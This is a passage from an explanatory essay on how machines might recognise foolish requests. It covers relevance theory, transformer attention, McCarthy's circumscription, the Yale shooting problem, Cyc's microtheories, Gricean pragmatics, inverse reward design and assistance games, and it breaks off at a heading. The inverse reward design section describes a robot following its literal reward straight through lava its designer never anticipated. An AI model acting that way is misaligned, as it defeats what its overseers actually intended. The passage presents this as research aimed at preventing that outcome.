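Even if any fact may matter, it doesn't follow that every fact needs checking. A fire may start in any room of a hotel, but the night porter doesn't have to keep checking every room, because each has a smoke alarm. Shanahan and Baars have proposed that the brain works somewhat like this. In their account, many specialised processes run at once, each partly responsible for judging what is relevant, and the useful contributions come together in a shared workspace. The difficulty is that every smoke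 alarm detects the same thing, while what makes a fact relevant varies. An alarm attached to what you know about window catches would have to go off for a request about a spare key, but stay quiet for most other requests about keys.

Faster searching doesn't solve this either. According to the encyclopedia, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, out of billions, in a fraction of a second. But someone has to type in those words, whereas a listener who hears about the key and the drawer has to think of the window without anyone mentioning it.

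### Relevance as effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson's own theory tries to explain how people manage this as well as they do. They define a piece of information as more relevant the more it affects your beliefs and the less effort it takes to process.

They illustrate this with a lottery in which the prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500 or $1,000", because you learn more from it for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a riddle that has the same effect but requires arithmetic. In the riddle, exactly one of two statements is true: that you haven't won $500, and that 49 isn't the square root of 2207. The square root of 2207 is about 47, so the second statement is true, the first is false, and you have won $500.

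Nobody can calculate the relevance of every fact before deciding which to think about, since that would take more effort than it saved. Sperber and Wilson suggest that people start with whatever comes to mind most easily. This depends on memory being well organized, and evolution and learning have arranged it so that useful things tend to come to mind together. If you notice a snake, for example, you think about snakes.

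They also offer an answer to the question of when to stop thinking, which Fodor called Hamlet's problem. Several lines of thought compete for attention at any time. The mind puts more effort into one that is producing results and drops it when the results tail off. It only needs to sense whether the results are getting better or worse, not work out a total score for each line.

On this account, R1D1 should have abandoned its proof about the walls, because nothing else followed from it. Sperber and Wilson make the same point about Fodor's "fridgeon", his invented term for any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge creates an astronomical number of new facts about fridgeons, but nothing else follows from them. By contrast, the words "lock myself out" bring to mind a person standing outside a door, with the drawer inside. The listener notices the conflict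 almost at once, and it changes what they think of the whole request.

The theory also predicts which requests people will fail to recognise as foolish. Suppose someone asks a friend to book Sunday dinner at a restaurant on an island for a group that includes Grandad, who has to be home that night. The plan fails only because the last ferry back on Sundays leaves at four. The friend may know the timetable and still make the booking, because nothing about dinner brought ferries to mind.

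Sperber and Wilson don't claim to have solved Fodor's problem, and they wonder whether it is well posed. They also have no theory of memory. Their critics Chiappe and Kukla objected that one could always explain a result afterwards by assuming that the right facts had been stored together. This is a serious gap for a programmer. Under the theory, one should start with what comes to mind first and stop when continuing is no longer worth the effort, but the theory doesn't explain how to build a memory in which the right things come first.

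### From "no fixed list" to "no program"

If the argument succeeds, no fixed list of facts is enough. To conclude that nobody can program the ability to judge requests, one must also assume that a program can find relevant facts only by using a list, or a rule for relevance, that someone wrote beforehand. Fodor's version of this assumption is that programs respond only to the form of individual representations, not to how those representations fit together.

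The premise needs a defence, because people judge requests in a second or two with brains of limited size. If brains are physical systems, then some physical mechanism either solves the relevance problem or gets round it well enough. This is why Dennett insists that everyone who wants to explain thinking faces the problem, and that AI deserves credit for discovering it. An argument that no mechanism could do this would also rule out brains. Fodor needed to show that programs are the wrong kind of mechanism, and his reasons apply mainly to programs that draw inferences from stored sentences.

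Some people also resisted the idea that the answer might be untidy. In an article on AI and philosophy, Dennett recalls a debate over Roger Schank's programs for understanding language, which stored large amounts of trivia that people rely on in conversation. Noam Chomsky and Fodor first attacked the whole idea of such programs as a conceptual error. By the end, Chomsky conceded that human understanding might be produced by hundreds or thousands of "jerry-built gizmos", but thought this would be a shame.

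Programmers routinely build useful systems out of thousands of untidy parts, so Chomsky's concession, if it is right, does not count against building a machine that judges requests well. It does count against a tidy definition of foolishness, and it would disappoint anyone hoping for an elegant theory of the mind.

### Networks that weigh a whole text

The language models in use today don't search through stored sentences one at a time, as Dennett's robots did. Most are transformers, networks in which each word of a text can draw on all the words before it. (Strictly, they work with tokens, which may be parts of words.) At each position *i*, the network calculates a weight for every position *j* up to and including *i*:

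*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the network calculates from the information it has at positions *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all the positions that *i* can draw on. A closer match between the two lists produces a larger weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network mixes in information from each position in proportion to its weight. It does this many times in parallel in each of dozens of layers. Training sets the numbers that determine what matches what, so nobody has to write a rule for relevance.

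A text of 1,000 words has about half a million such pairs, which is very little work for a modern computer. The network can therefore process its whole input in a predictable time, without making R2D1's list of things to ignore. Each word's contribution also depends on the words around it, so the calculation isn't confined to the form of one sentence, the limit that worried Fodor.

The network's information about locks and houses is stored in billions of numerical settings fixed by training, not in the text. The network applies all of these settings, or in some designs a selected part of them, to each word it processes. The calculation per word does not grow with the number of facts about elephants stored in the network. This solves the problem that destroyed R1D1, which was running out of time.

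A neural network's design doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. Some philosophers have argued that the relevance problem arises for neural networks too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. One form of it clearly does, because a network can give too little weight to a phrase like "in case I lock myself out". The design also doesn't ensure that what the network has learned is consistent, so it may handle a fact correctly in one conversation and overlook it in the next because the wording was different. Testing is needed to find out whether training gets the weights right often enough.

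The network also can't weigh a fact that is in neither the text nor its training, such as the broken window catch. A person who had never visited the house wouldn't know about the catch either, and would have to ask. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, which lets them bring up considerations that the request didn't mention. But they then face Hamlet's problem again, because they have to choose what to consider next and when to stop.

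## Attempts to write circumstances down in logic

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), John McCarthy proposed giving a machine common sense by writing facts as sentences of logic and having a program deduce what to do. His example is a person at a desk at home who has to get to the airport. From premises such as at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), the program deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)), meaning that the person should walk to the car.

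When McCarthy presented the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said it belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, and pointed out that the right action also depends on the time of the flight, the distance and the speed of the car. He didn't believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones. McCarthy replied that he had simplified the example on purpose. He thought the simple version already raised the conceptual difficulties, and that it would be easy to add the rest once someone had solved them.

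Bar-Hillel thought the plan faced an obstacle of principle, while McCarthy thought that after some hard conceptual work, the rest would only take labour. McCarthy spent much of the next 35 years on that conceptual work.

### One more condition

The main obstacle McCarthy met was the qualification problem, the impossibility of listing every condition that must hold for an action to have its intended effect. His *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. However many conditions you add, somebody can think of another.

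He illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. You object that the puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, and the solver answers that it doesn't rule one out either. After you exclude bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When you give up and explain the solution, the solver complains that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

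Adding to the river-crossing puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat could rule out unintended answers. McCarthy considered that cheating, because people understand the puzzle without these additions. He wanted a form of reasoning that would reach the normal reading from the puzzle as it stands.

### Assuming that nothing is wrong

This requires non-monotonic reasoning, because the program must withdraw the conclusion "the boat will get them across" if a leak is added to its facts.

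McCarthy's solution was circumscription, a rule for assuming that the only exceptions are those that the known facts force on you. McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, uses a predicate Ab, for "abnormal", to stand for whatever might be wrong. Applied to the rowboat, it might look like this:

1. Boat(*x*) ∧ ¬Ab(*x*) → Usable(*x*)
2. Leaks(*x*) → Ab(*x*)
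3. LacksOars(*x*) → Ab(*x*)
4. Boat(*b*)

Line 1 means that a boat is usable unless something is wrong with it. From these lines alone, ordinary logic can't prove that boat *b* is usable, because nothing rules out a leak. Circumscription adds a condition that Ab must apply to as few things as the axioms allow. If *A* is the conjunction of the four lines and *V* stands for the other predicates that may vary (here Leaks, LacksOars and Usable), the result is:

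*A*(Ab, *V*) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀*V*′ [ *A*(Ab′, *V*′) ∧ ∀*x* (Ab′(*x*) → Ab(*x*)) → ∀*x* (Ab(*x*) ↔ Ab′(*x*)) ]

In words, any other choice of predicates that satisfies the axioms and makes an abnormal thing normal must also make some normal thing abnormal.

The first Ab′ to try in the formula is one that is true of nothing. All four lines hold if nothing leaks, nothing lacks oars and *b* is usable. The smallest possible set of abnormal things is therefore empty, so *b* isn't abnormal, and by line 1 it is usable. Adding Leaks(*b*) makes *b* abnormal by line 2, so the empty set no longer satisfies the axioms, and the program can no longer conclude that the boat is usable.

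This is an elegant way to handle unmentioned conditions, and it needs no probabilities. McCarthy doubted that anyone could assign a probability to there being a bridge, given three missionaries and three cannibals. He also observed that people settle on the normal reading before bridges or sea monsters occur to them. But he didn't claim that the conclusion was certain. If six people turned up at a riverbank with this problem, you would treat "there is no bridge" as a guess and might go and look. He wrote that the guess is correct only if you took all the relevant facts into account.

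McCarthy also saw circumscription as a convention between people who make requests and people who carry them out. If I hire you to build a bird cage and you leave off the top, I needn't pay, even though I never said that my bird could fly. If you put a top on and I complain that it was unnecessary because my bird is a penguin, a judge will tell me I should have said so. The asker is expected to mention anything abnormal, so the builder may assume that everything else is normal.

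That works for cages because the customer knows about the penguin. But someone who makes a foolish request usually hasn't noticed what is wrong with it. The person who wants the spare key in the kitchen drawer doesn't mention a problem because they haven't thought of one, so their silence isn't evidence that the plan will work.

### The gun that unloads itself

Judging a request also involves predicting what will happen if you carry it out. McCarthy hoped that minimising abnormality would help with this too, by letting a program assume that events leave most things unchanged. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a small example, later known as the Yale shooting problem.

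In one example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who was alive at the start. T(*f*, *s*) means that fact *f* is true in situation *s*, and result(*e*, *s*) is the situation after event *e* happens in situation *s*.

1. T(alive, *S*₀)
2. T(loaded, result(load, *s*))
3. T(loaded, *s*) → Ab(alive, shoot, *s*) ∧ T(dead, result(shoot, *s*))
4. T(*f*, *s*) ∧ ¬Ab(*f*, *e*, *s*) → T(*f*, result(*e*, *s*))

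Line 3 means that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which is an exception to the rule that living people stay alive. Line 4 is the general rule that facts, such as being alive, persist unless something is abnormal. No line makes waiting abnormal, so we would expect the victim to die. But two different histories satisfy the axioms with the fewest possible abnormalities.

| | Intended history | Unwanted history |
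|---|---|---|
| After loading (*S*₁) | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting (*S*₂) | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting (*S*₃) | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | Being alive ends with the shot | Being loaded ends with the wait |

In the unwanted history, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. This seems absurd, but the history has only one abnormality, as does the intended history, and neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both histories are minimal. Circumscription supports only what is true in every minimal history, so the program can conclude only that the victim ends up either alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott showed that two rival logics of default reasoning failed in the same way.

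People prefer the intended history because they reason forwards in time and put off assuming anything abnormal for as long as they can. Yoav Shoham built a logic around that preference, and Vladimir Lifschitz devised a version of circumscription that could express it. Hanks and McDermott accepted that such repairs handled the example but thought the repairs gave up the original idea. Circumscription was meant to provide one general rule for minimising exceptions in the right way, but now the programmer had to work out the right conclusions first and then choose an ordering that produced them. The ordering can also be wrong. If several years pass between loading and shooting, it is reasonable to suspect that the gun is no longer loaded.

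Many other researchers offered repairs. Baker and Ginsberg proposed one in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, although they remarked that it was hard to imagine what another response could contribute. Their repair is based on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on how it arose.

Raymond Reiter's repair, published in 1991, did without minimising when the program makes its predictions. For each fact that can change, the programmer writes one successor state axiom, which states exactly when the fact will be true after an action. In the shooting example two are enough:

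Loaded(result(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = load ∨ Loaded(*s*)

Alive(result(*a*, *s*)) ↔ Alive(*s*) ∧ ¬(*a* = shoot ∧ Loaded(*s*))

The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded already. (In Hanks and McDermott's simplified world, even firing the gun doesn't empty it.) So the gun is loaded in *S*₁ and *S*₂, and the victim is no longer alive in *S*₃. The program has to treat loading, waiting and shooting as different actions, but it doesn't have to compare histories. The method also needs only one axiom for each property that can change, however many actions there are.

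The axioms work because the double arrow makes the listed causes the only causes. If an accomplice might remove the bullets during the wait, the first axiom is false and the programmer has to rewrite it. Reiter's separate axioms for when each action is possible also assume a complete list of preconditions. His method therefore solves the narrow frame problem for worlds whose causes somebody has fully listed, but it assumes the qualification problem is already solved.

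### Facts that are true in one context and not another

Even a complete list of causes would depend on what its words mean and on assumptions the programmer didn't think to state. In *Reifying Context* (1988), an unfinished draft, McCarthy starts by conceding that no statement of the facts can be completely general. He then proposes making the context part of the formula.

In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), McCarthy writes ist(*c*, *p*) for "proposition *p* is true in context *c*". In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective, and his mother's maiden name has no value. In the context of American legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court justice, and his mother's maiden name was Jackson.

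*Lifting rules* carry facts from one context to another. Suppose a simple theory of toy blocks contains the rule that if *x* is on *y*, then *x* is above *y*. It doesn't mention time, because in that theory nothing moves. A robot that does move blocks can still use it:

1. The robot's own context includes the fact on(A, B, *S*₀), meaning that block A is on block B in situation *S*₀.
2. A lifting rule turns this into ist(*c*₁(*S*₀), on(A, B)), where *c*₁(*S*₀) is a context in which *S*₀ is the only situation and nobody needs to mention it.
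3. A second lifting rule brings the blocks theory into that context, and the program deduces above(A, B).
4. The program leaves the context and puts the situation back, which gives above(A, B, *S*₀).

A lifting rule can also change a fact as it moves the fact from one context to another. McCarthy imagines that General Electric and the US Air Force both keep databases of jet engine prices, but make different assumptions about spare parts. If General Electric lists an engine at $10 million without spares, and the spares cost $2 million, a lifting rule can add the two to get the $12 million that the Air Force's database should show. Without the rule, a program that compared the two prices would wrongly report an error.

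The question about water in the refrigerator fits this notation well. A programmer can write one rule for what counts as water in a thirsty person's context, and another for the technician with the film. The rules don't cover how to tell which context a question belongs to. The first answerer went wrong at this step, and Dreyfus's regress of contexts starts there too. McCarthy wrote that programs should pick the appropriate meaning automatically, but he called when and how a system should step outside its current context "entirely an open subject".

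In *Context as a Spurious Concept*, Hirst complained that McCarthy and his co-author Saša Buvač never define a context. He argued that they just assume it is a kind of container that propositions can be true in and that a reasoner can enter and leave. McCarthy had deliberately left the term undefined, because he took an engineer's attitude and expected several notions of context to be useful. That is a reasonable defence, since programmers use many things they can't define.

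McCarthy's notes also contain an admission that is harder to answer. He distinguishes poor contexts, such as the blocks theory, which can be described completely, from rich ones, such as a conversation. He wrote of rich contexts that "we cannot list all the common assumptions of the participants". This is very close to Winograd and Flores's premise. McCarthy thought it did no harm, because a program can use some facts about a context without having all of them. But people make requests in conversations, and an unlisted assumption may be what makes a request foolish.

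### Cyc and its microtheories

The largest attempt to write common sense down in logic was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. The expert systems of that time, programs that reproduced a specialist's knowledge, were impressive in their own fields, but McCarthy complained in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that they were "brittle". They lacked knowledge that practically everyone has, so programmers struggled to extend them beyond their original scope. Lenat employed people to write that knowledge down in a formal language, for as long as it took.

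A collection of that size soon contains contradictions, such as that vampires don't exist and that Dracula is a vampire. R. V. Guha therefore built contexts into Cyc, mostly as *microtheories*, which are bundles of statements that share assumptions. Each microtheory has to be consistent only with itself and with the more general ones it inherits from, so one about fiction can include the statement that Dracula is a vampire. Microtheories also shorten searches, because a program answering a question about Victorian novels can skip the one about jet engines.

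Somebody still has to decide which microtheory a statement belongs in. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), Lenat proposed locating each context along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. This is a sensible scheme, and it would do some of what a listener does. In the spare key example, it would select facts about present-day houses and discard facts about medieval castles. But it would select facts about the wallpaper as well as the door, because no dimension separates facts that affect the plan from facts that don't.

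Legal categories can depend on fine details of circumstance. Franklin (2003), who cites Lenat's paper, discusses the legal class of wild animals. Bees are wild, become the property of whoever hives them, and are wild again when they swarm. A parrot may become a domestic animal, but a young parrot that hasn't acclimatised is not one, and neither is a performing bear. Franklin argues that the class isn't a closed list of species that could easily be programmed. A programmer could write a rule for bees, but would first need to know about swarming.

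Cyc's staff entered millions of statements by hand over about four decades, and Lenat led the project until he died in 2023. Cyc found paying customers for particular applications, but it didn't become the general store of common sense that other programs rely on. Lenat had also hoped it would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading, and it never did. It is hard to tell why Cyc fell short, because the company that owns it has kept most of it private. Outsiders have had little chance to test whether it lacked facts, couldn't find the right ones, or was too slow to use them. Its record is decent evidence that the work takes enormous labour, but weaker evidence that no amount of labour would have been enough.

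### The line someone has to write

The spare key example shows where circumscription depends on the programmer. KeyIn(*p*) means that the spare key is in place *p*, and GetsIn means that the asker can get back into the house after being locked out.

1. KeyIn(*p*) ∧ ¬Ab(*p*) → GetsIn
2. KeyIn(drawer)
3. BehindDoor(drawer)

Line 1 means that a spare key gets you in unless something is wrong with where you keep it. Minimise Ab, and nothing in these lines forces the drawer to be abnormal. The program concludes that the asker will get in, and approves the request. It does so even though line 3 states that the drawer is behind the locked door. The fact that ruins the plan is in the database and has no effect, because no line connects it to Ab. The missing line is:

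4. BehindDoor(*p*) → Ab(*p*)

Line 4 makes the drawer abnormal, so line 1 no longer applies and the program can't conclude that the plan will work. But line 4 is the listener's objection, and whoever wrote it had already seen the mistake, as had whoever wrote the six facts for the planning program.

Leaving out line 3 instead has an odder result. If the program may vary which places are behind the door, it will conclude that the drawer is not behind the door, because that minimises the number of abnormal things. McCarthy reported the same problem with birds. Ostriches are abnormal because they can't fly, so a program that minimises abnormality may infer that there are no ostriches unless someone mentions one.

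McCarthy's side can reasonably reply that nobody needs to write line 4 specially for keys, because it follows from a more general law that people can't pick up things in places they can't get to. The same law covers umbrellas, sandwiches and passports. If a moderate number of such laws generated most of the exceptions, a program could object to plans that its programmer had never considered. In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed that researchers make an all-out effort to write such laws in logic, and McDermott (1987) recalls in *A critique of pure reason* that the proposal inspired a small community to try.

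But the general laws have their own exceptions, such as the broken window catch. A programmer can add an exception for open windows, then another for windows too high to reach, and each is easy to add once somebody has thought of it.

### Principle or labour

Bar-Hillel's objection, as he stated it, sets too high a standard. People don't consider every fact either, and he admitted that they often fail to find the right premises. A program that doesn't consider a sea monster nobody has ever seen is doing no worse than a sensible person rowing a boat.

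McCarthy was right that the conceptual difficulties appear in small examples, such as the Yale shooting problem, which has only four axioms and three events. He also expected that solving these difficulties would make it easy to add complexity, but that prediction has held up poorly. Reiter's axioms handled the Yale shooting problem neatly but left the qualification problem unsolved.

McCarthy pointed out that including irrelevant facts does no logical harm in circumscription, so a programmer could in theory put in everything and use the formula to sort out what matters. But the formula is hard to compute. Circumscription quantifies over predicates, which takes it beyond first-order logic, and Hanks and McDermott noted that no general procedure can even determine how many minimal models a set of axioms has. They thought that researchers rarely wanted to know what followed from their circumscription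 axioms, which ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations". However, Lifschitz had proved that the formula reduces to first-order logic for some useful classes of axioms, and a programmer can choose to use only those classes.

Completeness is a more serious problem. If you tell someone that the rowboat is made of cardboard, they will see at once that it won't do, although they have probably never thought about it before. A logical program will infer this too if someone has written down enough about cardboard, water and floating. Otherwise it will assume that nothing is wrong, as circumscription is designed to do. Nobody has proved that a finite set of general laws couldn't cover nearly all such cases, but people have been trying to write these laws since the 1970s and have succeeded only in restricted domains. McCarthy himself wrote that his formalism still lacked, among other things, a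 way to specify which facts to take into account.

Language models greatly reduce this labour. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested having language models propose statements for a system like Cyc, which could also check the models' output. A programmer could ask a model how a spare key might fail to help, and add each answer as a line like line 4. A logical system could then confirm that its verdict follows from the lines it has, and show the user which line decided it. It couldn't confirm that the list includes the line that matters in this house. The model would have generated the list using criteria for relevance learned in training, which nobody has written down.

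## Inferring what the asker wants, and when to ask

A doctor who hears "I need something stronger for my headaches" treats the request as evidence about what is wrong rather than as a full statement of what to do, because the patient may need glasses. Several lines of research apply this idea to machines. The program considers purposes the asker might have, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities based on the request. It then takes the action with the best expected result, which may be to ask a question.

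### What a cooperative speaker would mean

The philosopher Paul Grice set out the basis of this approach in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He observed that conversations are usually cooperative, and that listeners rely on this to work out things the speaker never said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, his maxims for cooperative speakers fall into four categories:

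- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: try to make what you say true.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver remarks that he is low on petrol, and someone tells him there is a station around the corner. The reply could be true even if the station were shut, but it would then be irrelevant, so the driver concludes that the speaker thinks the station is open. If the speaker adds "but I don't know whether it is open", the driver drops that conclusion, a kind of retraction that non-monotonic logic allows.

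The person who said there was water in the refrigerator followed the maxim of Quality but broke the maxim of Relation. This describes the mistake well but gives a programmer little to work with, because a relevant answer is one that suits the purpose of the conversation, and the program still has to find out that purpose. The encyclopedia reports a similar complaint from critics, who think the maxims are too undeveloped to explain many of the inferences people make.

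### A listener in two equations

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned part of Grice's account into arithmetic. In their model, now known as the rational speech act model, a listener sees a set of objects *C*, hears a word *w*, and has to work out which object *r* the speaker means. The listener first imagines how a speaker would choose a word for each object:

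P(*w* | *r*, *C*) = (1/|*w*|) / Σ_w′ (1/|*w*′|)

|*w*| is the number of objects that the word fits, and the sum runs over all the words that fit *r*. Speakers therefore prefer words that fit fewer objects, which is a numerical version of the maxim of Quantity. Frank and Goodman derive the formula by assuming that the probability of a speaker choosing a word is proportional to exp(α*U*). *U* is how informative the word is minus the effort of saying it, and α is how reliably the speaker picks the better word. The formula follows if α is 1 and every word takes the same effort.

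The listener then uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the word to the object:

P(*r* | *w*, *C*) = P(*w* | *r*, *C*) P(*r*) / Σ_r′ P(*w* | *r*′, *C*) P(*r*′)

P(*r*) is the prior, the probability that the speaker would refer to that object at all, before the listener hears the word.

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so "blue" is evidence for the blue square.

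| Object | Chance that a speaker who means it says "blue" | Listener's verdict, all objects equally likely beforehand | Listener's verdict, circle 60% likely beforehand and the others 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 60% | 33% |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 40% | 67% |
| Green square | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column shows how much the interpretation depends on the prior. If the two people had just been talking about the circle, the listener would take the same word to refer to it.

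Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, each of whom bet on words or objects. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the bets of people playing the listener (*r* = 0.99, or 0.87 without the easy cases where the model predicted 0 or 100). But the model's prior came from people. Frank and Goodman knew of no method for computing which object would stand out in a given context, so they told a separate group that the speaker had used an unknown word and asked them to bet on what it referred to. The model then combined that group's bets with the meaning of the actual word.

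Later versions also infer the speaker's goals. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank credit this with explaining hyperbole, irony and metaphor. A version for the refrigerator could replace the coloured shapes with purposes such as "wants a drink" and "is looking for damp". Somebody would have to supply that list too; in the experiment, all the possible answers were on the screen.

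### Reading an instruction by what its author had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to the objectives that engineers give robots. An engineer usually states an objective as a reward function, which scores outcomes. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, has maps of dirt and grass in mind when she rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and the quickest route goes through it.

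They propose that the robot should treat Alice's scoring as an "observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". Alice plays the part of the speaker, and her scoring is the word she chose:

P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M̃*) ∝ exp(β *w*\* · *φ̃*)

Alice wrote down the weights *w̃*, and *w*\* are the weights that would express what she really wants. *M̃* are the maps she had in mind, and *φ̃* lists how much of each terrain a robot following *w̃* would cross on those maps. The number β measures how good she is at writing objectives. In words, Alice is likely to write weights that would have worked well, by her real standards, in the situations she was thinking of. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *w*\*.

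Alice's maps had no lava, so the entry for lava in *φ̃* is zero whatever she wrote, and the true weight on lava could be anything the prior allows. So the robot can't tell whether she doesn't mind lava or forgot about it.

Suppose a robot gets a penalty of 1 point for every square of dirt it crosses. A shortcut crosses four squares of dirt and three of lava, and a detour crosses twelve squares of dirt. If lava has no penalty, as in Alice's scoring, the total penalty is 4 for the shortcut and 12 for the detour. If the penalty for lava is really 20 a square, the shortcut's total is 64. A robot that plans for the worst of these possibilities takes the detour.

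In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such a robot entered lava less often than one that took the scoring literally. This held even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. But a robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, so they expected that asking the designer further questions would be important.

The method suits a case like King Midas's, since he was thinking of ornaments when he made his wish and overlooked food. However, it must be given *M̃*, whereas a listener has to guess what the asker was picturing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also don't expect it to perform well unless its prior includes something close to the true objective.

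### Two players with one goal

Alice writes her objective once and leaves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already described a setting in which the person and the machine keep responding to each other. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. At each step the human and the robot both see the state of the world *s*, choose actions, and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human act.

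Because the reward is shared, the robot benefits from learning what the human wants, and the human benefits from teaching it. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so paperclips are worth slightly more. A human working alone would make two paperclips. But a robot that saw this, and had no earlier information about θ, would estimate θ at 0.75 on average and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the value of the human's items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

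Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies needs only the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ, not the whole history. This makes the game a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard kind of planning problem with hidden facts, though such problems are still hard to solve.

Two of the game's assumptions cause trouble with foolish requests. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, point out that someone must list the possible goals in advance, and that the robot is uncertain only about the goal. But people who make foolish requests usually know what they want. They have missed something about the world, which can't happen in this game.

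### Which Sydney?

Someone tells an assistant, "Book the cheapest flight to Sydney." There is a Sydney in Australia and another in Nova Scotia. Suppose the assistant gives Australia a probability of 0.9 and Nova Scotia 0.1, a wrong booking counts as a loss of 100, and a question counts as a loss of 2 for the time and annoyance. Booking Australia without asking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the assistant should ask. With these losses, guessing is better only if the chance of being wrong is below 2%.

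Now suppose the trip was for a meeting that the organiser has moved online, and the asker hasn't read the email announcing the change. If "the trip is pointless" isn't among the assistant's hypotheses, it asks which Sydney, is told "Australia", and books a useless flight, even though its reasoning contains no errors. The table compares its estimates with those of an assistant that gives the missing hypothesis a probability of 0.3 and keeps the same ratio between the probabilities of the two cities.

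| What the assistant does | Expected cost without the hypothesis | Expected cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| Books Australia | 10 | 37 |
| Asks which Sydney, then books | 2 | 32 |
| Asks whether the trip is still needed and, if so, which Sydney | 4 | 3.4 |

Without the hypothesis, the useful question looks like a waste of 2. The email doesn't help either, because Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the strength of the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero.

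Adding a catch-all hypothesis, such as "something else is wrong", with a probability of 0.05 would give every booking an expected cost of at least 5, so the assistant would ask "Are you sure?" every time. The asker, who still hasn't read the email, would answer yes. A helpful question has to mention that the meeting has moved, and the assistant can't derive that from a hypothesis that isn't about meetings.

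A competent programmer could code this calculation in an afternoon. But it only determines what the assistant should do about a possibility that is already on the list with a sensible probability. To recognise the request as foolish, the assistant must first list "the trip is pointless" as a possibility and judge how likely it is, which is the relevance problem again.

### Learning the list

Ma and colleagues avoid the need for a prewritten list by letting the set of goals grow and shrink during a conversation. In their system, a language model proposes goals that the user might have and removes those that no longer fit. In one version, the model also compares the remaining sets of goals in pairs, and the program estimates each set's chance of being right from its wins and losses. For example, a user who starts with "buy cake ingredients" may turn out to want a dairy-free vanilla cake for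 twelve, which nobody needs to have listed beforehand. Ma and colleagues report closer agreement with users' wishes in shopping, household and coding tasks, but don't claim that the method finds the best answer.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the goals must be listed in advance. A language model given the organiser's email could easily propose that the trip is unnecessary. But the model's training determines which problems it detects, as it does when a model proposes lines for a logical system, and the equations only determine what to do next.

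*Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) used a language model to suggest why someone might be asking a question. The model's suggestions were plausible but stayed close to what the question mentioned, while people's suggestions were more varied and often involved social aspects of the situation. For example, someone who asks for a flight to Sydney may be going to placate a client, so the trip may still be worthwhile even if the meeting has moved online.

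The machine could also notice that its list is inadequate. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposed that a robot should learn less from a person's correction when none of its hypotheses explains the correction well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) developed the idea and tested it with people guiding a robot arm. The method helped the robot recognise when it couldn't explain what they were doing. The biggest limitation was that a wrong list may still explain the person's behaviour quite well. In the Sydney example, "The asker wants to go to Australia" explains the request perfectly, so the assistant has no sign that its list is inadequate.

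### People who don't choose well

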